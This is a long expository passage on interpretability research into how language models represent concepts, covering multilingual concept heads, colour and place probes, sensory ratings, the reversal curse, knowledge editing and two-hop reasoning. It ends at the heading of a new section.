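The researchers gave the models lists of ten words, for instance in French, followed by English translations of the first nine, and checked whether the models supplied the tenth. Other tasks required synonyms, antonyms, capitalization, or exact copies of either English words or nonsense made from random tokens. They then ablated the top-ranked heads of one kind by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary documents.

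Removing Llama-2-7b's concept heads lowered its accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. Removing its token heads left it unable to copy nonsense, but it could still translate and find synonyms and antonyms. It could copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head can do it. The two results together are convincing because if translation were merely a more fragile task than copying, removing the token heads should have damaged it too.

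When asked to copy whole sentences, models with ablated token heads sometimes paraphrased them instead. One sentence described a commentator who had "in many cases" caught himself "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b wrote that he had caught himself "many times" and was "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light", and it left out the original's "not without pleasure". Most of the meaning survived while the wording and word order changed, much as when the patient read "canary" as "parrot". Under the same ablation, Llama-3-8b rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. The other three models failed to produce an equivalent program, so the paraphrases are not always faithful.

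The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of nonsense. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms, and made the model's paraphrases much worse. The sentence about the poet became a statement that the writer agreed with his own comments. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two mechanisms may still be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on much less text. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which fits this suggestion, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

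Removing concept heads damaged translation less for single-token French words than for longer ones, possibly because token heads can help when one token is the whole word. The evidence for two routes is therefore strongest for words that the tokeniser splits.

### The same meaning in another language

A head that copies whole words might still copy them as words of a particular language. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between translation prompts. In one example, Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish "niño" into Italian. They recorded the outputs of its top concept heads at the last token and patched them into a prompt where the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They report that the model then wrote "孩子", Chinese for "child". The patch carried over the meaning of "niño" but not the instruction to write Italian.

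The effect was strongest with about 80 heads. Slides from a talk, *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026), give the success rate as almost 40%. This is close to the model's accuracy when it translates from Japanese to Chinese without any intervention, so the patch could hardly have done much better. The scoring was fairly generous, since an answer counted if it contained any of several accepted translations or formed part of one. Even so, a model translating some other Japanese word would rarely write the Chinese for "child" by accident.

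The heads that supply function vectors, which set a model's task, had the opposite effect. When Feucht and colleagues patched these heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English. Meaning and output language seem to depend on largely different heads, though the division isn't complete. In both Llama models, the same head ranked first for concept copying and for function vectors, and patching function-vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian.

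### Arithmetic with meanings

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors from a much simpler network supported arithmetic in which king − man + woman gives a vector close to queen. A large model's activations contain more than a word's meaning, including its spelling and what it rhymes with, which could interfere with the arithmetic. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the concept heads to filter out this extra information.

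An attention head reads from an activation through a matrix *V* and writes its result through a matrix *O*, so the product *OV* determines what information the head passes on. The researchers added these products for the 80 top concept heads *h* in Llama-2-7b:

*L* = Σ *O*ₕ*V*ₕ

To get a vector for Athens, they ran the model on "She travelled to Athens" and took the activation at the last token. They did the same for the other places and computed

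*L*(Athens) − *L*(Greece) + *L*(China)

The attempt succeeded if *L*(Beijing) was the nearest vector among all the words in the task. For capital cities, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47% using the raw activations. The filtered arithmetic was about as accurate as the model itself was at naming the capital after seeing five examples. Summing all the model's attention heads gave worse results than summing only the concept heads, so the improvement depended on the choice of heads. A matrix built from token heads worked better for spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

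As built, *L* greatly shrinks most directions but removes none completely, although the paper refers to a concept subspace. The arithmetic worked about as well when the researchers kept only the strongest 256 of its 4,096 directions.

The same matrix can separate the senses of one word. Feucht and colleagues applied it to the activation at the end of "cardinals" and decoded the result into tokens. The tokens related to sport, the Catholic church or birds, depending on the sentence. Because the spelling was the same each time, the heads must pick up some information that the model computed from the context.

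The experimenters tested the arithmetic on only one model, and "Beijing" had to rank above only the other countries and capitals on the list. The arithmetic cannot work for some relations. With opposites, the same step would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and back again, which can happen only if the step is zero. Other relations, such as the one between a national park and its state, may be too complicated for a single step.

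A successful result is also easy to overinterpret. The step from country to capital is roughly the same for Greece and China, but this could be because writers use "Athens" and "Greece" much as they use "Beijing" and "China".

### Shared features and the pull of English

An internal representation that a model uses for several languages might just be an English word. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, examined this in Llama-2, whose training text was 89.70% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final decoding step to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

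In one prompt, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first half of the layers, the logit lens showed neither the right Chinese word nor its English equivalent. Around the middle, "flower" became likely, though the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese "花" overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent a concept that lies closer to English than to other languages, because English dominated the training text. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and then out of it. The logit lens alone can't show which explanation is right, because it turns every activation into tokens, whether or not the activation represents a word.

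Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a stronger English bias in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" showed up in English in the middle layers, while grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not. They also had four models generate sentences in several languages. In Mandarin, 71% of the words passed through English in Gemma-2-27b, but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose developers trained it on 23 languages.

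The result of their steering experiment is harder to attribute to the logit lens. They computed a direction for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language and used it to steer text in another. Directions from English sentences generally worked better than those from sentences in the language the model was writing. If the models' concepts were entirely neutral between languages, the source of the direction should have made little difference.

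The strength of the bias seems to depend on the training text. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues found in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* that a smaller Aya model, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, draws on related languages during translation rather than a single one. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* studies models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks. In the early and late layers, the choice of sub-networks depends on the language, while in the middle layers different languages tend to use the same ones. The models also perform better in languages whose middle-layer routing resembles that of English.

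The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They approximated the model's neurons with more interpretable features, traced how those features affected one another, and checked the results by intervening on the model. In every language, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, and separate features tracked which language to answer in. Of the 27 features they labelled as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

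They could change each part of this computation separately:

- Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used.
- Replacing the features for size with features for heat, also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer, which was still the opposite of "small".

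The first change worked only when the synonym features were at about four times their normal strength, although that threshold was similar in all three languages.

English still had a special role. The shared features for largeness often pushed directly towards "large" or "big", while French and Chinese answers depended more on features specific to those languages. Lindsey and colleagues describe a multilingual representation with English as the default output. This is compatible with much of what Schut and colleagues found, because a concept can be common to several languages and still be easier to express in one of them.

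To see how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. In a preliminary follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap grew with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact of stray features accumulating, so they compared single sentences. In translated paragraphs, the last sentences shared more features than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences shared fewer. This suggests that the model represents the content more fully as it processes more of the text.

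Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. The antonym circuit therefore shows that a model can combine language-independent parts in this way, but not how often it does.

### From shared meanings to causes

These experiments rule out the idea that a model represents only tokens. They are also evidence against the sceptic's view that a model holds many unconnected traces, at least for word meanings, because the model uses the same set of heads or features for several languages and tasks.

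Bau Lab's *Week 0*, course notes from the group behind the copying experiments, describes concepts inside models as structures that stay the same across languages and phrasings, and adds that "they are what the words point to". The experiments support the first claim much better than the second. A feature shared by "king", "roi" and "国王" could belong to the symbol level alone, since all three are expressions for a king. English and French writers mention kings alongside the same things, such as crowns, heirs and taxes. A model that learned only which words appear together would still benefit from using one feature for both languages, because what it learned about "king" would help it predict text about a "roi".

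The tasks also require little beyond word meaning. A model can know that "large" is the opposite of "small" without knowing what makes anything large. Haiku's recall of Austin by way of Dallas and Texas is closer to knowledge about the world, but it doesn't involve causes either.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, tested causal reasoning across languages. They wrote 400 short causal chains in matching English and Chinese, such as a toaster heating, the bread toasting and the aroma spreading, and asked models for the final result. They also wrote each chain in reverse, so the toaster example began with the aroma. Their main test model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model that handles both languages well. When it answered correctly, its activations were very similar across the two languages and both orders.

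Reversed chains caused more trouble in Chinese, where writers usually put the cause first. The model tended to follow that order and treat the opening phrase as the cause, even when the sentence stated that it was the final effect, and so got the answer wrong. Even the correct answers show only that the model could follow a chain written out in its prompt, which takes no prior knowledge of toasters.

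## Colour, place and touch learned from text

A model may use one feature for "red" and "rouge" and still have no information about what red looks like. But text contains some traces of the physical world. Writers pair red with orange when describing a sunset, mention Lyon alongside Grenoble, and remark on the smell of roses. Researchers have tested how much a model can learn about the physical properties of things from such traces. They began with colour, because psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people.

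### Comparing two sets of distances

Three numbers specify a colour, but a model's vector for "red" has hundreds or thousands, so researchers can't compare the two directly. Instead, they compare how similar colours are with how close their vectors are. Red looks more like orange than like blue, so the model's vector for "red" should be closer to its vector for "orange" than to its vector for "blue".

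CIELAB is a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Distances in it roughly match how different two colours look. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, converted each distance *d* into a similarity

*s* = exp(−0.001 *d*²)

which falls almost to zero for distant colours, on the assumption that beyond some point two colours simply look different. Here is an example with invented distances and two invented models:

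| Pair | Distance | Similarity to the eye | Similarity in model A | Similarity in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 30 | 0.407 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| red–blue | 60 | 0.027 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| orange–blue | 80 | 0.002 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Kendall's τ measures how closely two columns agree in how they rank the rows. For every pair of rows, it checks whether both columns put the same row higher. It then subtracts the number of mismatches from the number of matches and divides by the number of pairs. Model A's ranking matches the eye's in all three comparisons, so τ = 1. Model B wrongly places orange closer to blue than red is, which gives two matches and one mismatch, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. With only three colours, a model with arbitrary vectors would get a perfect score one time in six, so a real test needs more colours.

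Kendall's τ can't show which word goes with which colour, because rotating all the colours together around the centre of the space would leave every distance, and therefore τ, unchanged. A high score shows only that relations among the words match relations among the colours, though on the conceptual-role view that is already a good part of meaning.

### Colour words in BERT

Abdou and colleagues took the 18 most common colour terms from data in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, and placed each term at the average CIELAB position of the samples people gave that name. They took vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all small models by later standards, using sentences that differed only in the colour and the object, such as "the skirt is red".

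The best layer of BERT reached τ = 0.24 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.23. These correlations were modest but statistically significant, and they vanished when the experimenters shuffled the colours. Most of the agreement came from broad groups. For example, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive. The order within each group did not match consistently.

Much simpler methods did nearly as well. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, also scored 0.23. A table of how often each colour term appears within three words of every other word scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large models encode the colour space markedly better than simple statistics do, but the lead in these scores is narrow, and choosing the best of many layers favours the large models.

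They also trained a linear map from the models' vectors to CIELAB positions. Its selectivity, here the variance it explained beyond a control with shuffled colours, was 0.76 for BERT and 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods. This test is less informative than it looks, because the vector for each colour sample was an average of word vectors, weighted by how many people used each word. A sample that half the people called "red" and half "orange" therefore got a vector halfway between those of the two words. A linear map could use this to place the sample correctly even if the vectors for "red" and "orange" were arbitrary, and the shuffled control does not rule that out.

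A colour term's vector matched perception less well when the term often appears in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better when it modifies many different nouns. This suggests that the models learned how colours relate to one another from descriptions of coloured things. People can apparently do something similar, since Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth had a good understanding of which colours are alike.

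### Naming directions from a few examples

If a model has learned the right relations between colour or direction words, it should need only a few examples to work out the rest, just as someone who learns which way is north can work out which way is south. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* on four GPT-2 models and the much larger GPT-3.

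The experimenters represented a direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". The prompt contained labelled grids for some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to label grids for others, such as south and west. Because similar grids might have appeared in GPT-3's training text, the experimenters also rotated the labels, so that "north" might mean the right-hand side. A model that works from the relations between directions should do equally well after the rotation. As a further control, they assigned the labels at random, which destroys those relations.

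GPT-3 got 30% of the unseen compass directions right in the ordinary grids, 29% in the rotated ones and 8% with random labels. Guessing among the eight directions would give 13%. When any of three answers counted, its scores were 60%, 61% and 9%. The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing when only one answer counted.

The colour version used red, green and blue values, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. GPT-3 was given the primary and secondary colours and many shades from one region, then had to name colours outside that region. It scored 23% with the original values, 21% after rotation and 11% with random labels. (The paper's discussion section gives the score as over 40%, but its results table gives 23%.) The scoring weakens this result because "blue" counted as correct for "navy blue", and blue was already among the examples. A model could get this right by copying the name of the nearest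 example, which would work just as well after a rotation. Stricter scoring gave lower numbers with the same pattern. The direction results are more convincing because the prompt contained no grid labelled "south" to copy from.

### A map in Llama-2

Place names allow a much larger test than 18 colours. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, and further sets for the United States and New York City. They also collected the names of historical figures with their years of death, the titles of songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates.

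They ran each name through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date, from the activation at the name's last token. They scored the probes on unseen names by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe explains. A nonlinear probe did hardly better, so the information is available along straight directions in the activations. *More than Correlation* (2023) also found city coordinates in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

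Gurnee and Tegmark point out that they could have gotten their own result even if the model represented only which country a place is in, with a separate feature for each country. The probe could give the France feature the latitude and longitude of the middle of France, and do the same for every other country. It would put Lyon and Lille at the same point, but that error is small on a world map. All the geometry would then come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

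To test whether the probe relied on country features, the researchers removed a whole country from its training data and then used it to locate places there. A probe that relies on country features would have learned no coordinates for that country. For the other sets, they held out a state, borough, century, decade or year. Because the same distance means different things in crowded and empty regions, they used a relative error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions would give 0.5.

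| Set (Llama-2-70b) | *R*² | Error, region or period included | Error, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Holding out a whole period barely changed the probe's error on dates. Holding out a country more than doubled its error on the world map, though the error stayed far below chance. The probe put held-out countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, since a hierarchy of region features that cross borders could give the same result. For instance, a feature for the Mediterranean would help a probe trained on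 Spain and Greece to place Italy. In New York, the probe did not do much better than chance on a held-out borough.

### What the interventions showed

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions. In Llama-2-7b they found one whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous work "was written in 19", held the neuron at a series of values, and recorded which digit the model predicted next. Changing the neuron changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. They also tried nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. The change in predictions is good evidence that the model uses something that varies with date when it answers a question about dates.

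The evidence for place is weaker. The experimenters set one space neuron at a time to zero and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, these were mainly descriptions of climate, including the codes for tropical climates. For another, they were mostly sentences that should end in "Europe", such as one about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes there. Both neurons clearly matter for some text about places. But a neuron for "in Europe" is the kind of region feature the objection describes, and a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show how much a neuron matters in general.

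None of these experiments changed the location that the model represents for a place. A direct test would shift the activation for Lyon northwards and check whether the model's answers about its climate, its distance from Paris and the length of its winter days all changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark say that they conjecture, but do not show, that the model uses these representations in a fuller model of the world.

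### Do place names that occur together explain the map?

Towns near each other tend to appear in the same sentences. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points to evidence that word co-occurrences alone preserve some properties of geographical maps. Earlier researchers examined whether the text of *The Lord of the Rings* preserves the layout of Middle-earth. The map in Llama-2 may therefore only reflect which names writers mention together.

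Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, turn this worry into a condition. Suppose a network computes activations from its data by a function *f*, and a simple probe *g* reads a map off the activations. They call the map learned only if no equally simple function *h* reads the same map directly off the data, so that

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x*

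has no solution among the simple functions. If a linear function of co-occurrence counts already gives the map, finding it in the network reveals little about what the network did. They name Gurnee and Tegmark's map as a case that needs more work before anyone can call it learned in this sense.

Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their point about scale is fair, but the decisive comparison would apply the same probe to co-occurrence counts, instead of activations, for the same 39,585 places.

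Generalisation to held-out countries helps against the objection about country features, but it does not answer this one either. French towns appear in text with Belgian and Spanish ones, so a map built from co-occurrences would also put France in roughly the right place after training on its neighbours.

Still, co-occurrence and geography can both explain where the map came from. Writers mention Lyon with Grenoble partly because the cities are close, and a model trained on text has no other way to learn their positions. The sceptic's case depends on what the model does with the result. It might keep a long list of associations from which a probe can reconstruct a map, or it might have a position for each town that it uses in many kinds of inference. The neuron for release dates is limited evidence of the second possibility for time. For place, the published interventions are consistent with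 both.

### Above, below and behind

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) intervened more directly on the positions of household objects. They gave a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

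They then tested whether spatial relations add like vectors. If so, adding the average activations for "above" and "left" should give the activation for "diagonally above and left". They compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was only 0.40 in the full activation space, but rose to 0.99 after the researchers projected the activations onto the two dimensions in which the relations differed most. This shows that the activations contain a plane in which the relations add almost as predicted. However, two vectors can differ in far fewer ways in a plane than in 3,072 dimensions, so the higher number partly reflects the projection.

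Tehenan and colleagues steered the model along the direction for a spatial relation and asked it where the object was. The model named the new relation in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens, but this would not explain why "behind", a single word, scored much lower.

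The larger problem is that the prompts contained the relation words and the model succeeded by producing one of them, so a direction that represents the word "above" would pass this test as easily as one that represents a position. It would be better to ask a question whose answer depends on the arrangement but doesn't name it, such as whether water leaking from the cup would reach the table.

### Smell, touch and movement

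Researchers can write down coordinates for colours and locations but not for the smell of a flower, so Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used ratings in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated in two large surveys, under matching instructions.

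Seven of the scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is and how easily people can picture what it names. Six measured experience through the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five measured experience through movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

On most of the seven non-sensorimotor scales, the models' ratings had a rank correlation above 0.50 with the human averages. Correlations on the sensory and motor scales were significantly lower. Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people, because people disagree with one another too. They counted the cases in which a model showed no sign of agreeing with a person less than another person would. With four models, this gave:

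- 16 of 28 cases on the non-sensorimotor scales
- 4 of 24 on the sensory scales
- 2 of 20 on the motor scales

GPT-4 did best, reaching this standard on all seven non-sensorimotor scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five motor scales.

The researchers then compared distances between words, much as Abdou and colleagues had done with colours. For example, "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both smell. The two GPT models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensorimotor scales (the correlation was about 0.02 lower), but did much worse on movement (about 0.21 lower). For the two Google models, the correlations for the senses and for movement were both more than 0.2 lower than for the non-sensorimotor scales, and did not differ significantly from each other. The steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory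 to motor therefore holds for only some of the models and measures.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the models trained on images agreed better with people's ratings related to vision, touch and how easily a thing can be pictured. The improvement on touch is plausible, since a photograph can show whether a surface is rough or smooth. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. Abdou and colleagues had earlier found no major difference when they tested two early vision-and-language models on colour, though they describe that work as preliminary. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and the gap may be smaller in current ones.

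Even perfect agreement on these scales would be limited evidence about material realisation. The models were asked how people rate each word, and someone who has never smelled a rose can know that people experience roses by smell. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Writers seldom mention the muscles people use to pick a flower, so poor agreement on the torso ratings may show only that the training text contains little about the torso's role. The ratings also don't show whether a model uses what it has learned about smell or touch when it answers other questions about the same thing.

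## Whether facts about one thing are stored together

In most animals, one sex produces large eggs and the other small sperm, a difference biologists call anisogamy. Small language models have gender features, and removing them changes the probabilities of "he" and "she". Would such features also control what a model writes about eggs and sperm?

Asking a model about a concept does not show whether it stores facts about that concept together. A chat model will explain that biologists call the sex with the larger gametes (reproductive cells) female. But biology textbooks contain almost the same explanation, so the model could have learned it as a separate piece of text while choosing pronouns by an unrelated mechanism.

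A better method, the integration test, is to change what the model represents about one thing, then check whether every consequence changes with it and unrelated answers stay the same. Suppose a model reads a story about a female seahorse, and an experimenter replaces the part of the activations that represents "female" with the part for "male". The model should then call the seahorse "he" instead of "she" and say that it produces sperm instead of eggs, but its answer about the seahorse's colour should stay the same. It should also say that the seahorse can carry developing young, because male seahorses do. A model that merely associates pregnancy with females would say that this seahorse can't.

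Most of the evidence that facts about one thing are stored in separate places comes from changing a model's weights, which tests how the model stores facts. Most of the evidence for reuse comes from changing its activations, which tests whether several computations use the same intermediate result.

### Facts learned in one direction

The simplest consequence of a fact is the same fact in reverse order. If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts like this one. The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in another 30. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact in the same order, then asked the model questions in both orders.

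| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. Exact matching does not explain the zeros, because the model, given a description, assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. It had not learned even a weak reverse link. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders did not help, nor did a larger dataset.

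GPT-4, a model of the same kind, can conclude that B is A when the prompt states that A is B. The failure therefore lies in what training stores in the weights.

Berglund and colleagues also tested models on facts about real people. With ten attempts at each question, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This test is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to avoid discussing private individuals. However, Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

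These models are now several generations old and the percentages are out of date, so later work on the cause is more useful. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traced part of the problem to the training objective. GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and a different way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact. These models did far better on reversals than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues also argue that more text alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare.

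Neither remedy shows that a model stores a fact only once. A model trained in both directions may have two associations, one for each direction. Testing this would require changing the fact in one direction and checking whether it also changes in the other.

### Edits that fail to spread

Knowledge editing comes close to that experiment. An editing method changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, without retraining the whole model. But few facts can change without changing others. For example, an edit that changes who a man's wife is also changes who his mother-in-law is.

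Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these further changes ripple effects. They built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, with questions about consequences up to two steps from the edited fact. The leading editing methods often failed to make the model's answers about these consequences agree with the new fact. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights, which matches the reversal results.

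The model may store the wife and the mother-in-law separately. Or, as with other failures to transfer, the edit may have produced the new answer through a shortcut that left a shared representation unchanged.

Edits can also spread to facts that should not change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposed that these side effects come mainly from correlations between facts in the model's internal space. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) linked the success of ripple effects to GradSim, which compares the gradients for two facts. If the weight changes that would teach the two facts point in similar directions, an edit to one is more likely to carry over to the other.

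So the facts in a model do overlap, but the overlap does not follow the logical connections between them. Editing one fact may fail to update another that depends on it, and may also disturb an unrelated fact. Researchers were still working on this problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

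Interventions on activations give more favourable results. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". This suggests that the model didn't rely only on a memorised pairing of Dallas and Austin.

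The researchers checked this by suppressing each group of features. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

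The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped the intermediate step of Texas, so a correct answer could come from either route or both. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the result is not limited to one company's model.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses another case from the same work that comes closer to showing a cause. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, although the prompt named no disease. When the experimenters suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, Haiku's first choice became decreased appetite, a sign of the alternative diagnosis, a biliary disorder.

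The model thus linked the symptoms in the prompt to another, unmentioned symptom through a disease that the prompt didn't name. Diseases cause their symptoms, so this is more than a geographical lookup. But medical texts list symptoms under the names of diseases, and a model could use those lists to get from symptoms to a disease, and from the disease to other symptoms, without representing how pre-eclampsia affects eyesight.

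### Facts from separate documents

Haiku's training text had mentioned Dallas, Texas and Austin together many times. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed this advantage by training a model on invented facts. One training example stated that Russ is married to Hay, and a separate one that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model then had to say where Russ's spouse was born, without writing out any steps.

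Researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on chains of two linked facts. For 450 chains, the training data included a two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts. The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when allowed to reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance on the 243 chains.

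Storing the facts in the wrong order could explain some of these failures, but probably not all of them. Information moves through the layers in one direction, so a model that finds Hay in layer 20 can't use a fact about Hay stored in layer 10. But if storage were random, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, and the models still failed. Models that received extra training to represent "Hay" in the middle of the computation failed too. They learned to do this for the training examples but not for new ones.

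The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document. They could do this without combining the facts, because training on that document also links Russ directly to Showing. They also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, where attention heads can retrieve them directly.

The most informative success combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered the combined question about 20% of the time, far less often than its knowledge of each fact would allow. Nothing in its earlier training connected Nadia with Scala's creator, so it must sometimes have combined the two facts internally.

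Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model represents a name differently when producing it than when reading it. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches the model to *produce* "Hay", while learning where Hay was born teaches it to look up the birthplace when it *reads* "Hay". The activation that produces the name may not work as the key for that lookup. Having the model write the name down solves this, because it then reads the name back as an ordinary token. The researchers call the success with real facts surprising and leave the reason open. The model may have seen Scala in so many contexts that it had already learned to look up facts about it from descriptions as well as from the name.

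Training can also teach a model a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code name. The models could then state that the unknown city was Paris and answer other questions about it, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. Models trained on single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes define the function. This kind of learning was unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated structures.

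These results are consistent with the failures with Russ and Hay because the training pressures differ. Identifying the city as Paris improves every prediction about its distances, as the reuse argument about kings requires. Hay appears in only two facts and at most one combined question, so the model gains little from connecting the two facts. Balesni and colleagues mention this as a limitation of their design. A model may well learn a hidden common fact when many predictions depend on it, but store two facts separately when almost no predictions depend on connecting them.

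### The J-space

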